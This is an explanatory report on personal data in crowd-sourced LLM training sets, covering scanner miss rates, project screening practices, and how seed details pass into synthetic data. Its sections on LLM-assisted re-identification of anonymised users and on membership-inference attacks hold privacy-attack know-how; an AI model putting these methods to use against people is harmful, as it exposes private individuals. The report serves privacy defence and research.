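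Scanners can also wrongly mask mathematics, because fractions and calculations look like dates and identity numbers. Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring*, studied 1,000 tutoring sessions that a US platform had already masked with Presidio. The researchers judged some of the masking wrong in almost 65% of the messages with masked text. In one message, Presidio had apparently replaced the end of a decimal number with a label for a driving licence.

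They then built a test set, MathEd-PII, by replacing the masked details with invented ones. On this set, Presidio with its basic name model wrongly marked 3,386 items as dates, although there were only a handful of real dates. Its recall was 74.7% and its precision 25.4%. Gemini 3 Pro, one of Google's strongest models at the end of 2025, reached a precision of 88.7% but a recall of only 76.0%. Telling it which messages were mainly about mathematics raised recall to 76.4%. Language models therefore avoided most of the false alarms on numbers but didn't find many more personal details.

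Some misses came from ordinary informal writing. In simulated examples based on real failures, Presidio found the name in "hey Olivia" but not in "hey olivia". It also found Alex in "Hi Alex," but missed it without the comma. The platform's own masking had left 159 names in the transcripts.

Recall on the original transcripts could be lower than these figures suggest. Zhou and colleagues never saw the unmasked text. They used a language model to look for details that the platform had missed, and reviewed its output on a sample of 100 sessions. If both the platform's scanner and the language model missed a name, it would count as ordinary text in the test set.

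Speech adds another source of error for projects that accept voice conversations. For *DialogPII*, Roller, Czehmann and colleagues (2026) created synthetic dialogues in 11 languages, turned them into speech and transcribed them with software. The transcription could turn a passport number into a string of words such as "one nine fr one two three", a format that Privacy Filter also has trouble detecting.

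Roller and colleagues trained separate scanners on the written dialogues and on the transcripts. Counting partial matches, the average F1 was 0.893 for the written dialogues and 0.855 for the transcripts. They also tested the scanner trained on written dialogues on transcripts of ten real phone calls between friends and relatives. When a detail counted as found even if the scanner gave it the wrong type, F1 fell from 0.951 to 0.850 in English and from 0.941 to 0.858 in German. Ten calls are a small sample, but the drop suggests that synthetic tests may overstate how well scanners work on real conversations, especially since the team had trained this one for conversations.

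### From missed details to exposed contributions

A low miss rate can still leave many contributions with something exposed, because each may contain several details. If a scanner catches each of five details with probability r, and each result is independent of the others, it catches all five with probability r⁵. For 500 contributions with five details each, this gives:

| Recall per detail | Chance of catching all five | Contributions that keep at least one |
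|---|---|---|
| 98% | 90% | 48 |
| 96% | 82% | 92 |
| 86% | 47% | 265 |
| 58% | 7% | 467 |

The rows correspond roughly to Privacy Filter's token recall on PII-Masking-300k, its whole-span recall on the same data, its results when a clue precedes the detail, and its results when there is no clue. Counting whole spans instead of tokens almost doubles the number of affected contributions, from 48 to 92, although some would keep only a fragment of a detail.

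Misses aren't independent. A scanner that overlooks "olivia" in one sentence will probably overlook it in the next, and it may miss several details in a contribution written in Turkish. At 86% recall, the scanner misses 350 of the 2,500 details. Those misses would affect 70 contributions if the scanner missed all five details in each, and 350 if each miss fell in a different contribution. At 98% recall, the range is 10 to 50. Because misses cluster, the true number of affected contributions is probably below the table's estimate, provided that recall is the same for every type of detail.

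But recall varies greatly by type, which can push the number up again. Suppose each contribution contains a name, an email address, a phone number, a postal address and a date, all with a clue in front. Using OpenAI's separate recall figures, the chance of catching all five is

0.994 × 1.000 × 0.919 × 0.414 × 0.894 ≈ 34%

About 331 of the 500 contributions would then still contain at least one personal detail, usually the address. A project should measure recall separately for each type of detail that matters to it, because average recall can be high even when recall for one type is low.

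Long documents are even riskier. Ji and colleagues cite an experiment by Osborne and colleagues (2022) in which a 5% miss rate led to leaks in 94.2% of documents under a standard replacement method. If misses were independent, a leak rate that high would require about 55 personal details per document. A donated history with hundreds of messages could easily contain that many.

### What remains when a scanner misses nothing

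Recall counts only the information that annotators labeled. If they labeled only the names, dates and numbers in the refund email, a scanner could score 100% and still leave in the sentence about the vet and the zoo's twin elephants. Some datasets label occupations and family relationships, but even Roller and colleagues only partly covered indirect identifiers, because annotators find them hard to label consistently.

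*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can identify people from text after direct identifiers are removed. The study used 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. One model summarised each user's posts and removed names, usernames and personal links, but kept details such as employers and interests. Another, with web search, then tried to identify the user. It named 226 correctly and 25 incorrectly, and gave no answer for most of the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

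Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these users were easier to identify than most because they had not tried to hide who they were. The researchers also tested their method on a more realistic case, using interviews about AI use that Anthropic had partly redacted and published. Of the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, the model correctly identified 9 and misidentified 2. The researchers had to judge these matches themselves, so the numbers are less certain than those for Hacker News.

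In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) tested masking more directly. They started with 1,250 of Anthropic's interviews and kept the 53 in which an earlier attack had identified the speaker or a small group that included the speaker. They masked these transcripts with Presidio and gave them to three language models with web search. Depending on the model, 26 to 40 of the 53 speakers were still identifiable.

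That is half to three-quarters of the group, but the researchers chose these people because they were identifiable. It is 2% to 3% of all 1,250 interviews. The true share could be higher, because the researchers didn't test the other interviews after masking and a stronger model might identify more people. In a dataset of a million conversations, 2% would be 20,000, though most chats probably reveal less about a person's career than an interview about their work.

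Rewriting the revealing passages worked better than masking names. An earlier method that uses a language model to rewrite text left 10 to 12 of the 53 people identifiable. Li and colleagues' method uses web search to find details that could identify the speaker, then replaces them with vaguer ones. The versions that adapted to each transcript left 0 to 7 people identifiable and kept 72% to 76% of the information the team wanted to preserve for research. A project would have to decide whether an example is still worth training on after losing that much.

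Language models can also link conversations that a project has published separately. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) describes an attack that linked two WildChat conversations by the same user, five months apart and among more than 40,000 candidates. When the researchers tried to group anonymised conversations by author, standard methods scored 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 is perfect and random guessing scored 0.1 to 0.3. Removing user codes from a dataset therefore doesn't reliably prevent a person's conversations from being linked. For the physiotherapist, that could let someone combine her town, job and birthday, even if each conversation seemed harmless.

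Writing style and subject matter can identify an author too. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) reports that language models picked the right author of anonymised scientific text from a set of experts in closely related areas 42% of the time, compared with 11% for human researchers. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that publicly available models can sometimes name an author from a single text, using a plain prompt and no special training. More reasoning helped them identify authors they had little information about. A model still needs other writing by the same author for comparison, so a researcher or blogger who contributes to a dataset is at greater risk than someone who has published nothing under their own name.

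## How do community projects check contributions, and what do they do with a hit?

A project that finds personal information in a contribution can delete the contribution, edit out the personal information or limit who can read the contribution. Deleting the contribution protects people best when the scanner is unreliable, but it loses the most data. Projects divide the work of checking differently among contributors, volunteer reviewers and software. The best-documented projects don't report how much personal information gets past their checks.

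### Six responses to a hit

| Response | Cost in data | Effect on meaning | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject the contribution | One contribution, and perhaps the contributor's goodwill | None | The text may stay visible where the contributor submitted it |
| Return it to the contributor | None, if the contributor fixes it | Small, because the author rewrites the text | The earlier version may stay visible |
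| Drop the whole record | Every message, vote and rating in it | None in the remaining records, but some tasks become rarer | Records in which the check found nothing |
| Mask the details | None | Gaps in the text | Missed details stand out, and indirect identifiers remain |
| Insert surrogates | None | Possible contradictions | Missed details remain but are harder to spot |
| Restrict access | None | None | Everyone with access can read the details |

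Returning a contribution to its author usually preserves more of it than any other response to a hit, and InstructLab normally did this. According to its overview of the review process, reviewers should go back to the contributor if something is wrong, and the timetable allows days for both the review and the changes. The author is the best person to make the repair. The physiotherapist who put a real patient into her question about knee exercises knows whether the date of the operation affects the answer, and she can invent a patient who needs the same advice. This only works if the author still answers messages, so it isn't an option for a website with hundreds of thousands of anonymous conversations.

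*compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a French government service where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. By February 2026, the service had collected over 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes. Before publication, a language model screens each conversation and flags those likely to contain personal or sensitive information. The project leaves out the entire flagged conversation, along with its votes and reactions, which removes about 5% of conversations.

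When a project drops 5% of a large dataset, the loss probably falls mainly on certain tasks. A visitor who wants a landlord's letter explained is much more likely to paste in a name than one who asks about photosynthesis. The published training data would then contain fewer examples of the paperwork that people often need help with.

Dropping records also removes long conversations more often than short ones. If direct identifiers were as common as in the donated ChatGPT histories and were spread randomly across messages, a project would lose about 4% of six-message conversations and 30% of 50-message ones. If each record were a donor's whole history, it would lose 95% of those of median length. A project with long records would therefore have to drop individual conversations or messages, or edit the identifiers out of the text.

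### Masking and surrogates

Masking replaces each detail with a label:

```
Before: Remind Marta Nowicka about her scan on 6 June. Her number is 020 7946 0321.
After:  Remind [NAME] about her scan on [DATE]. Her number is [PHONE].
```

A surrogate is a realistic invented value:

```
Before: Remind Marta Nowicka about her scan on 6 June. Her number is 020 7946 0321.
After:  Remind Helen Price about her scan on 17 June. Her number is 020 7946 0884.
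```

Masking is the simpler of the two, but it can destroy information that the example needs. "[NAME] owes [NAME] £200" doesn't show who owes whom, so a project needs numbered labels such as [NAME_1] and [NAME_2]. It also has to mask the request and the response consistently. If it masks Marta Nowicka's name in the request but misses it in the response, the name remains in the part that fine-tuning trains the model to write.

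Even with perfect masking, a model learns to write placeholders, as in Szep and colleagues' experiments. If asked to write a reminder to a patient, it might address it to "[NAME]". Surrogates, which replace real details with invented ones, avoid this because the model trains on ordinary names and dates. Any surrogate it later reproduces is an invented detail.

Surrogates can also hide the scanner's mistakes. If the scanner finds 95 of the 100 names in a dataset and those 95 are masked, the five it missed are plainly real. If the 95 are replaced with surrogates instead, a reader sees 100 names and has no obvious way to tell which five are real, so a name picked at random is real only 5% of the time.

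That protection fails in two common situations. If the scanner replaces "Marta Nowicka" with "Helen Price" twice in a letter but misses the third mention, a careful reader could notice that both names seem to refer to the same person and work out which is real. Surrogates also don't protect against someone who already knows Marta Nowicka and searches the dataset for her name, because the search will find any copy the scanner missed.

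Invented values can contradict the rest of the text. If a letter gives a birth date and an age, changing only the date makes the age wrong. Moving every date in a record by the same number of days preserves the intervals between them, but the new dates may not match holidays mentioned in the text, such as a Christmas party now dated in March. An invented phone number might also belong to someone. The numbers in the example are safe to print because they come from a range that the UK's communications regulator reserves for film and television. If a project keeps a list of which surrogate replaced which name, anyone who obtains it can restore the names throughout the dataset, so the project needs to protect or delete the list.

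Termignon and colleagues decided against masking because it can be incomplete, distort the meaning or leave people identifiable. They are looking into alternatives but will keep dropping whole conversations until they can reliably reduce these risks. Their concern about incomplete masking is well founded, because dropping a record requires only one hit, while masking has to find everything. Suppose a scanner finds each detail with a probability of 80%, independently of the others:

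| Details in the conversation | Chance that masking leaves at least one | Chance that dropping fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 4% |
| 5 | 67% | 0.03% |

The real advantage is smaller because misses cluster in the same conversations, and neither method helps if the scanner misses every personal detail in a conversation. Dropping also means that a false alarm can remove a whole conversation instead of a few words. It could remove most of the data in the mathematics tutoring sessions where Presidio mistook thousands of numbers for dates.

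Dropping a whole conversation also removes indirect identifiers that masking would leave, such as the vet's remark about the elephants, as long as something in it triggers the check.

### Restricting access

A project can leave the text unchanged and limit who may download it. compar:IA does this with its raw data, which is available only for research on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models. Researchers can still study the conversations that the filter removed, including those it removed by mistake. But the files still contain personal details, and their safety depends on how carefully the project checks applicants and how well the applicants protect their copies.

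Restrictions also have to apply everywhere the data is available. On Hugging Face, 778 people requested access to the three filtered datasets, but the French government's data site offers the same datasets without requiring a request. The project therefore can't know who has a copy, though this matters less for filtered data than for raw data.

Restricting downloads also does not control what happens after training. Termignon and colleagues surveyed people who had requested access, and model training was the most common main use among the 25 who replied (32%). A developer can keep the dataset on a secure server and still release a model that has memorised details from it.

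### Who does the checking?

Some projects expect contributors to do the first check. InstructLab's guides told people to keep personal information out of their examples, and the submission form included a box to confirm that they had done so. This takes a project almost no work, but a contributor can tick the box without rereading the text. Contributors also had a reason to use real documents for some of the skills the project wanted. The guide invited examples of summarising text and finding unresolved items in a meeting transcript, and the quickest way to write a meeting example is to paste in a real transcript.

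Volunteer reviewers did the next check. OpenAssistant's volunteers had already tagged messages in 2023, and its moderators could delete them. InstructLab's reviewers used the checklist in *Triaging contributions*, which doesn't define personal information or give examples of it. A reviewer would probably notice a home address, but two reviewers could easily disagree about whether a colleague's first name and job title count as personal information.

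InstructLab already had a tool for this check, called Insights, although when the repository closed, the checklist still had a note that the check "may eventually be automated". Insights ran whenever someone opened or updated a pull request (a request to add files to the project). It looked for personal information, hate, abuse, profanity and sexual content. It posted a public comment saying the analysis was in progress, then another with the result. If it found a possible violation, the second comment linked to a report that highlighted the text and gave confidence scores. Reading the report required a GitHub login.

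Insights gave reviewers a useful second check, but it scanned text that was already public. It ran only after the file passed a separate format check, so a misplaced space could leave a phone number online and unscanned until the contributor fixed the file. A public comment about a possible violation could also draw attention to the text before anyone removed it. The project already asked contributors to test their examples with a program on their own computers. A scanner in that program could have warned them before they submitted their examples.

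Insights didn't scan linked documents either. When a contribution taught a model facts, the tool checked its questions and answers but not the source document it linked to. The project limited the risk by accepting only Wikipedia articles as sources, which rarely contain a private person's contact details. The gap would matter much more to a company that used the same process with its own documents.

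ShareLM gives contributors more time to change their minds. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) describes a browser extension that records its users' conversations with chatbots and donates them to a public dataset. A banner shows when it is recording and has a button to stop. The extension keeps each conversation on the user's computer for 24 hours so that the user can reread it and delete it. After that, it sends the conversation to the project's server, where a script removes names, addresses, phone numbers and some other details. The team also checks the data by hand before each release.

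The donor can catch things no scanner could. She may be the only one who knows that "Rosie" is her neighbour's daughter and not a character in a story. But she has to remember to look, because a conversation she ignores goes to the server automatically after a delay. She can also skip the delay with a "Publish Now" button. In a trial with ten people, half said they had used the extension's window to rate or delete conversations. The paper doesn't report rating and deleting separately, so it's unclear how many people used the delay to protect their privacy. Donors can also only delete whole conversations, so removing one name means losing the rest of the conversation.

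A project can reduce the need for checking by choosing tasks that don't call for personal information. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) asked 283 people to compare assistants. They assigned each person a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement, with a list of topics to choose from. They did this instead of letting participants bring their own tasks because they wanted to avoid requests such as rewriting a personal email.

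This probably kept out most information about third parties. It is less likely to have kept out information about the participants, since a personal statement describes its author's life. It also limited the study's results for human users to a few writing tasks, while real users also want help with code, contracts and medical letters. A project that collects training data this way would have the same gap in its dataset.

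Names in requests can also reach a model that is trained to imitate users. In the same study, Suh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the users' side of WildChat so that it could play the user when they trained assistants. Any name that WildChat's scanner had missed in a request would have been in the text the model was trained to write. The team released the resulting models publicly.

### Information that the project itself asks for

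Screening can't remove details that a project wants to keep. InstructLab required each contribution to include the contributor's username and a file crediting its sources, and some of these files give a contributor's full name. Contributors also had to sign off their changes to confirm that they had the right to submit them. The sign-off command InstructLab recommended adds the name and email address from the contributor's settings.

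These details give volunteers credit and show who vouched for the licence, but they also make an otherwise anonymous example easier to trace. If a contributor writes about "a patient at the clinic where I work", readers may be able to identify the clinic from her username. Examples that IBM supplied for the same repository list only "IBM" as the creator. A project could protect volunteers in a similar way by keeping their names in a private record and publishing a code instead.

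compar:IA avoids the problem by not requiring accounts. It collects no names or email addresses, and its only identifiers are short-term session codes. This makes it harder to connect one visitor's conversations over several months. It also means that the project doesn't know who its users are, so it can't tell whether its votes come mostly from students, for example.

ShareLM gives each user a random code, and users can add their age, country and gender. Anyone who wants the project to delete their conversations has to supply the code as proof that the conversations are theirs. The code also links everything that person has donated. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest using it to group each user's conversations for research on personalised models, but grouping also makes users easier to identify. A project could avoid this by keeping the user codes on its own server and publishing each conversation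 with an unrelated code. It could still find a user's conversations when asked to delete them, but researchers could no longer study how the same person's requests change over time.

### Removing text that is already public

*Triaging contributions* tells reviewers who find personal information in a pull request to clean the files before closing the request. Closing it first makes the problem worse, because this cuts the link to the contributor's copy of the files while the page that shows the changes stays visible. Reviewers also have to edit any comments that mention the information and delete the earlier versions of those comments, because GitHub keeps a history of edits.

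The old saved versions of the files, which GitHub calls commits, can still be found, so the procedure protects against casual readers more than against someone who copied the address of an old commit. The only reliable remedy for an exposed password or API key is to cancel it and issue a new one, which isn't possible for a birth date.

Ordinary review habits can create more copies of personal information. *Triaging contributions* asks reviewers to explain rejections in as much detail as they can. That helps when the problem is a repetitive example, but if a comment quotes a phone number, the comment has to be cleaned up too. InstructLab also discussed uncertain cases in public meetings. A project that works in the open needs a private channel for discussing personal information, and a rule that reviewers describe the detail ("the phone number in question 3") without repeating it.

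The repository's owner archived it on 9 September 2025, a week after the project announced that it would split into separate components and focus on tools for tuning models. InstructLab's GitHub page still lists the collection of examples as a public archive, with about 1,300 copies in other accounts. Someone who finds their name in the archive can no longer open a request there to have it removed. The owner would have to unarchive the repository to change a file, and the change wouldn't reach the other copies.

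compar:IA and ShareLM both have forms for reporting personal information that their filters missed. compar:IA's maintainers then remove the conversation by hand. ShareLM's users can ask for their own conversations to be deleted or report someone else's, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues warn that other people have very likely saved older versions by then. Both forms depend on someone noticing the problem. The embassy official whose name a visa applicant typed into a chatbot is unlikely to search a dataset that she has never heard of.

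Deletion is harder still in merged datasets. Most of the 2.3 million conversations in the ShareLM collection come from other datasets, including WildChat and Chatbot Arena. The ShareLM team's 24-hour delay, script and manual check apply only to conversations from its own extension, and the team takes no responsibility for how the others were collected. If WildChat's creators deleted a conversation, it would stay in ShareLM until someone removed it there too. A project that republishes other people's data should therefore keep each record's original identifier and regularly check the source for deletions.

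### What contributors are told

ShareLM is unusually frank in its terms, warning users that the content of their conversations might identify them. It asks them to leave out names and email addresses, and explains that deletion may come too late. Don-Yehiya and colleagues add in their paper that nobody should assume the text is fully anonymous, even after the script has run. Because scanners miss some personal information, these warnings are more accurate than a promise to anonymise everything.

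compar:IA's visitors have to tick a box agreeing to the reuse of their data before they can start. Termignon and colleagues say that people are often reluctant to submit confidential or work-related prompts because the project may publish them. As a result, they think the data probably underrepresents professional uses such as law and healthcare. For privacy, this reluctance is a success, since the safest personal detail is one that the visitor never types. It also means that the 5% figure can't be applied to a private chatbot, whose users have less reason to hold back.

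InstructLab's warnings were less consistent. It clearly prohibited personal information in its contributor guides, but put the admission about old commits in its guide for reviewers. In its instructions for beginners, it told them that they were working on their own copy, "so don't worry about making mistakes", and that they could delete it and start again. That is fine for a misspelt folder name but bad advice for a pasted phone number, because the copy may be public as soon as the contributor saves it.

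The other people mentioned in the text don't see any of these notices, but projects could at least make the warning to contributors more specific. Contributors can easily take "Don't include personal information" to mean their own information, so a warning like "Change the names of your clients, colleagues and relatives" would make it clear exactly what to look for.

### Measuring what gets through

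OpenAssistant, InstructLab, compar:IA and ShareLM all describe their checks, but none of them gives a miss rate. compar:IA's 5% is the share of conversations that its judge flagged, which is a different quantity. If the judge finds a share R of the conversations with personal information and raises no false alarms, the share of all conversations that it flags, f, and the share that it misses, m, are related by

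m = f × (1 − R) / R

The judge in the audit of publicly shared chats found 69 of the 100 conversations that experts had marked. compar:IA's judge flags 5,000 of every 100,000 conversations. With the same 69% recall, it would miss about 2,250 others, but with 95% recall it would miss only about 260. Both estimates of missed conversations would be lower if some of the flags were false alarms. Since the published flag rate is compatible with either estimate, it is little help in judging how safe the released data is.

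Reports from the public can't fill this gap, because they include only the misses that someone noticed and reported. When an InstructLab pull request closed, the service behind Insights received a notice that showed whether reviewers had accepted the contribution. The project could have used these notices to calculate how often reviewers accepted contributions that the software had flagged, but the notices would not have shown how often the software and the reviewers both missed something.

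A project can estimate its misses by having people read a random sample of the contributions that passed. If they read 300 and find no personal information, the project can be about 95% confident that the true share is below 1%, because a share of 1% would produce an empty sample only about 5% of the time:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

To lower the limit from 1% to 0.1%, reviewers would have to read about 3,000 conversations instead of 300. At two minutes each, 300 conversations take ten hours and 3,000 take 100. Ten hours is realistic for a volunteer project, but a limit of 1% still allows up to 1,000 affected conversations in a release of 100,000.

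This assumes that the readers notice everything, which they won't. Two people can estimate how many details they both missed by reading the same sample separately and comparing their lists. Suppose one finds 40 personal details, the other finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The first reader found 24 of the second reader's 30, or 80%, so her 40 are probably about 80% of the total, which would be about 50. Together they found 46, so they missed about four. The number missed is probably higher, because details that one person overlooks, such as an unusual combination of town and job, are often hard for the other to spot too.

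Reading a sample of what the filter removed is also useful. If most of it is harmless, the project can recover useful data by adjusting the filter. compar:IA could do this with the raw data it already keeps. InstructLab could have tested its whole process by adding invented names and phone numbers to a few trial contributions in a private copy of the repository, then counting how many its reviewers and software caught.

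## Do personal details in seed examples pass into synthetic training data?

Personal details in seed examples can pass into synthetic training data because the model that generates the data has the seed examples in its prompt and can copy a name from them. In the closest experiment so far, half of the generated texts repeated a direct identifier from the prompt. But nobody appears to have measured how often this happens with short seed examples like InstructLab's.

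### From five examples to thousands

InstructLab's method comes from Sudalairaj, Bhandwaldar and colleagues (2024), in *LAB*. They sort tasks into a tree and attach a few hand-written examples to each task. The paper asks for one to three examples, while InstructLab requires at least five question-and-answer pairs. A "teacher" model, in this case the open model Mixtral, then does four jobs for each skill:

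1. It writes new questions. The prompt names the task, shows a seed question and asks for diverse questions in "the same style and format".
2. It discards questions that are off-topic, harmful or impossible for a language model to answer.
3. It answers the remaining questions, with the seed examples as a guide.
4. It scores each pair from 1 to 3 and removes the poor ones.

The developers then fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining pairs. For the skills phase, Sudalairaj and colleagues made seven training passes over 550,000 samples.

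Neither filter checks for personal information. The scoring prompt has the teacher mark down answers that are wrong, irrelevant, incomplete or unsafe, so a polite and accurate letter to a real patient could get full marks. The teacher also cannot determine whether the patient is real.

When a contribution is meant to add factual knowledge, the teacher model also receives a source document and checks that its answers are faithful to that document. Red Hat's version of the format requires at least five passages copied exactly from the document, with three question-and-answer pairs for each. If a passage names a private person, a teacher model that follows its instructions may well repeat the name.

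### One patient in one seed

Suppose the physiotherapist contributes five examples of turning clinic notes into reminders. Four are invented, but one request is real: "Turn this note into a friendly reminder: Marta Nowicka, retired ferry captain, knee check on 6 June." The teacher might do any of the following:

| Teacher's method | New request | What remains of the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | "Turn this note into a friendly reminder: Marta Nowicka, retired ferry captain, eye test on 9 July." | Her full name and former job, with a false appointment |
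| Paraphrase | "Text Marta, who used to captain the ferry, about her knee appointment on 6 June." | Her first name, former job, knee problem and date |
| Invention | "Turn this note into a friendly reminder: Paul Adeyemi, baker, hearing test on 2 March." | Nothing |

Copying is the easiest to detect, but it can also attach false medical details to a real person. A search for "Nowicka" would miss the paraphrase, but anyone who knows the local ferry could recognise her from it.

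Her name can also multiply. If the teacher writes 1,000 examples for this task and each prompt shows one of the five seeds at random, about 200 examples come from hers. If one in ten of those keeps her name and the student goes through the data seven times, it trains on examples with her name 140 times:

1,000 × 1/5 × 1/10 × 7 = 140

Furukawa and Oprea found no consistent effect below ten repetitions, but Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026) tested larger numbers in *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*. They added 100 invented patients to 5,000 synthetic medical records, gave each patient a made-up drug name, and included each patient's record between 1 and 64 times. They fine-tuned two models for two passes over the data, then prompted them with each record up to the drug name. Qwen3.5-4B had a 16% chance of producing the name if the record had appeared once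 and a 99% chance if it had appeared 64 times. For the larger gpt-oss-20b, the chance rose from about 1 in 37,000 to 69%.

Those were exact copies, but a teacher model's variations would differ from one another, so the effect could be weaker. Still, a generator can easily repeat one mention of a patient often enough to reach the number of repetitions at which these models memorised the most.

InstructLab also planned to retrain its models at least weekly from the current seeds, so her name could go into every new batch of synthetic data until someone corrected the seed.

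### Scanning the seeds and the output

A scan of the seeds is the obvious first step, because it can stop the name before it multiplies. But if the scanner misses it there, the output offers more chances. Suppose the scanner has only a 30% chance of recognising the name in any one example. If the results were independent, its chance of finding at least one of the 20 copies would be

1 − 0.7²⁰ ≈ 99.9%

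The real chance is lower because a scanner that misses a name in one example tends to miss it in others. But the wording varies between examples, and even a comma can affect whether Presidio finds a name. If the project has recorded which seed produced each example, a reviewer can trace a single hit back to its seed and delete every example generated from it, including paraphrases that a search for the name would miss.

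An output scan also covers details that were never in the seeds, such as a real person's address that the teacher memorised during its own training. But most names in the output will be invented, and a scanner will mark those too. A project can narrow the list by checking which names and numbers also occur in the seeds or source documents. A file of five examples contains few names, so a person can quickly decide which ones matter.

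In *Private Seeds, Public LLMs*, Ma and Rajtmajer (2026) screen for personal information before and after generation. They mask structured details in the seeds, summarise the text, have a model write variations, discard those most similar to the originals and scan the rest. With Reddit posts about financial hardship as seeds, a detector found personal information in 0.5% to 1.2% of 1,000 synthetic samples, depending on the model. That rate includes invented details, so the share with real ones may be lower, but it excludes anything the detector missed. Ma and Rajtmajer also warn that they tested each sample separately. A rare combination of details that recurs across many samples could still identify someone.

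### How often do models copy from the prompt?

Zhao and Field (2025), in *Controlled Generation for Private Synthetic Text*, come closest to measuring whether personal details in seed examples pass into synthetic data. They put three real court cases in a prompt and had a 1.3-billion-parameter model write a new one. Half of the outputs contained at least one direct identifier from the prompt, and two-thirds contained at least one direct or indirect identifier. On average, 31% of the prompt's direct identifiers reappeared.

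These rates probably overstate the risk for InstructLab, because they come from a small model prompted with long legal documents full of names. Mixtral is much larger, and in InstructLab it is explicitly instructed to write diverse questions. But it is also instructed to match the example's style and format, and a name can easily look like part of the format.

Zhao and Field then tried two defences. They listed the real identifiers before each case and ended the prompt with a list of invented ones for the new case, which reduced the share of outputs with a direct identifier to 3.25%. When they also blocked the model from producing any word on the real lists, the share fell to zero. When Presidio made the lists instead of human experts, 0.77% of outputs still contained an identifier, though some outputs in that test were nearly empty.

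Blocking suits seeds because the list of words is short and the project can write it before generation starts. But blocking made the outputs less like real court cases, with similarity falling from 0.78 to 0.66 on a scale where 1 is best, and the outputs still shared much of their wording with the prompt. Blocking the word "Nowicka" also wouldn't stop the model from mentioning the ferry captain.

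Evidence from tabular data suggests that using fewer examples increases the privacy risk. Byun, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Risk In Context*, gave models real rows from 35 datasets and asked for similar ones. They then used 13 attacks to infer from the synthetic rows which real rows had been in the prompt, and reported the best result. They measured success by AUC, the chance that an attack scores a record that was used higher than one that wasn't, so guessing gives 0.5. For Llama 3.3 70B, the AUC was 0.713 with 32 rows in the prompt and 0.625 with 128. Taking the best of 13 attacks raises both figures somewhat. InstructLab's five pairs are far fewer than 32 rows, although they are text, not tables.

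A copied name matters most if the student model learns it. *KnowledgeSG* (2024) tested this by masking names in the original data and checking whether the trained model could restore them. Models trained on synthetic text restored far fewer names than models trained on the originals. Among the synthetic methods, those that put real examples in the prompt gave the least protection, although the differences were small.

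None of these studies tracked a name from a short seed example through a teacher model and its filters into a student model. A project could do this by putting an invented patient's name in one seed example, counting how often it appears in the synthetic data, and testing whether the student model outputs it.

### When the generator was trained on private records

InstructLab's teacher model receives the seed examples only in its prompt. Other projects fine-tune the generator itself on private records and publish its output. This makes leaks harder to detect, because any record could influence any output.

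In *The Canary's Echo* (2025), Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues tested whether someone could tell from synthetic text alone that a private record had been in the training data. They started with about 43,000 film-review excerpts and 120,000 news articles, and wrote or set aside 1,000 test records, known as canaries. They added a random half of the canaries to the training data, 12 times each, and fine-tuned Mistral-7B on the result. The model then generated a synthetic dataset as large as the original.

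The attacker in this test has the synthetic data and the text of a canary, and has to decide whether the canary was in the training data. The best attack counts how often each word follows another in the synthetic text and uses these counts to estimate the canary's probability. It then divides by the average estimate from the synthetic data of four comparison models:

score = P_released(canary) / average P_comparison(canary)

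A high score suggests that the generator was trained on the canary. The table shows the AUC, with a second attack for comparison in which the attacker can query the generator itself:

| Canaries | Synthetic text only | Access to the generator |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary film reviews | 0.741 | 0.911 |
| Ordinary news articles | 0.676 | 0.993 |
| Unusual text among film reviews | 0.620 | 0.999 |
| Unusual text among news articles | 0.654 | 0.996 |

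Synthetic text therefore leaks information about the records behind it, but much less than the model that generated it. A canary had to appear 8 to 16 times as often in the training data to be as detectable from the text as from the model. The attack could also rarely identify canaries with confidence. In a later test with 16 copies of each canary, it detected 4% to 10% of those included in the training data when set to wrongly flag 1% of those left out.

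The synthetic data contained almost no text copied from the canaries. A 50-word canary shared an average of 4.9 four-word sequences with the synthetic data if the model had been trained on that canary, and 4.1 if it hadn't. For eight-word sequences, the average was 0.1 in both cases. A scanner would find nothing to mark, because the evidence that the model was trained on a canary lies in small shifts in which words occur together.

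The most unusual canaries were the easiest to detect with access to the generator and the hardest to detect from the text, because the model had memorised them but rarely generated anything like them. The same might be true of a random phone number, which would make it harder to detect if a project published only the text. For film reviews, however, canaries with an ordinary opening and an unusual ending were more detectable than those that were unusual throughout (0.760 against 0.673). A clinic note with a standard opening and an ending unique to one patient has a similar structure.

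This test of privacy is deliberately strict, because the attacker already has the canary's exact text and can train comparison models on the rest of the private data. A successful attack reveals only that a record was used, not anyone's name, though this still matters if the dataset covers, say, patients of an addiction clinic. Prompt copying exposes the name itself to anyone who reads the output, but a project can search for that name.

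### Rewriting every record

A project can also use synthetic text as a privacy measure by having a model rewrite each contribution and training only on the new versions. How well this works depends on the instructions. Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues first asked models to paraphrase medical records while "preserving every medical fact". In their example, the paraphrase kept the patient's name, birth date, address and social security number. They then asked for any rare or distinctive detail to be replaced with a plausible invented one, and this changed all four.

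To measure the effect, they ranked each planted drug name against 6,300 similar invented names by the probability that the fine-tuned model gave it. This is how often the planted name came first:

| Training text | Qwen3.5-4B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Original records | 86% | 73% |
| Paraphrased by Qwen3.5-4B | 30% | 7% |
| Paraphrased by GPT-5.5 | 12% | 4% |
| Distinctive details replaced by Qwen3.5-4B | 24% | 6% |
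| Distinctive details replaced by GPT-5.5 | 5% | 1% |

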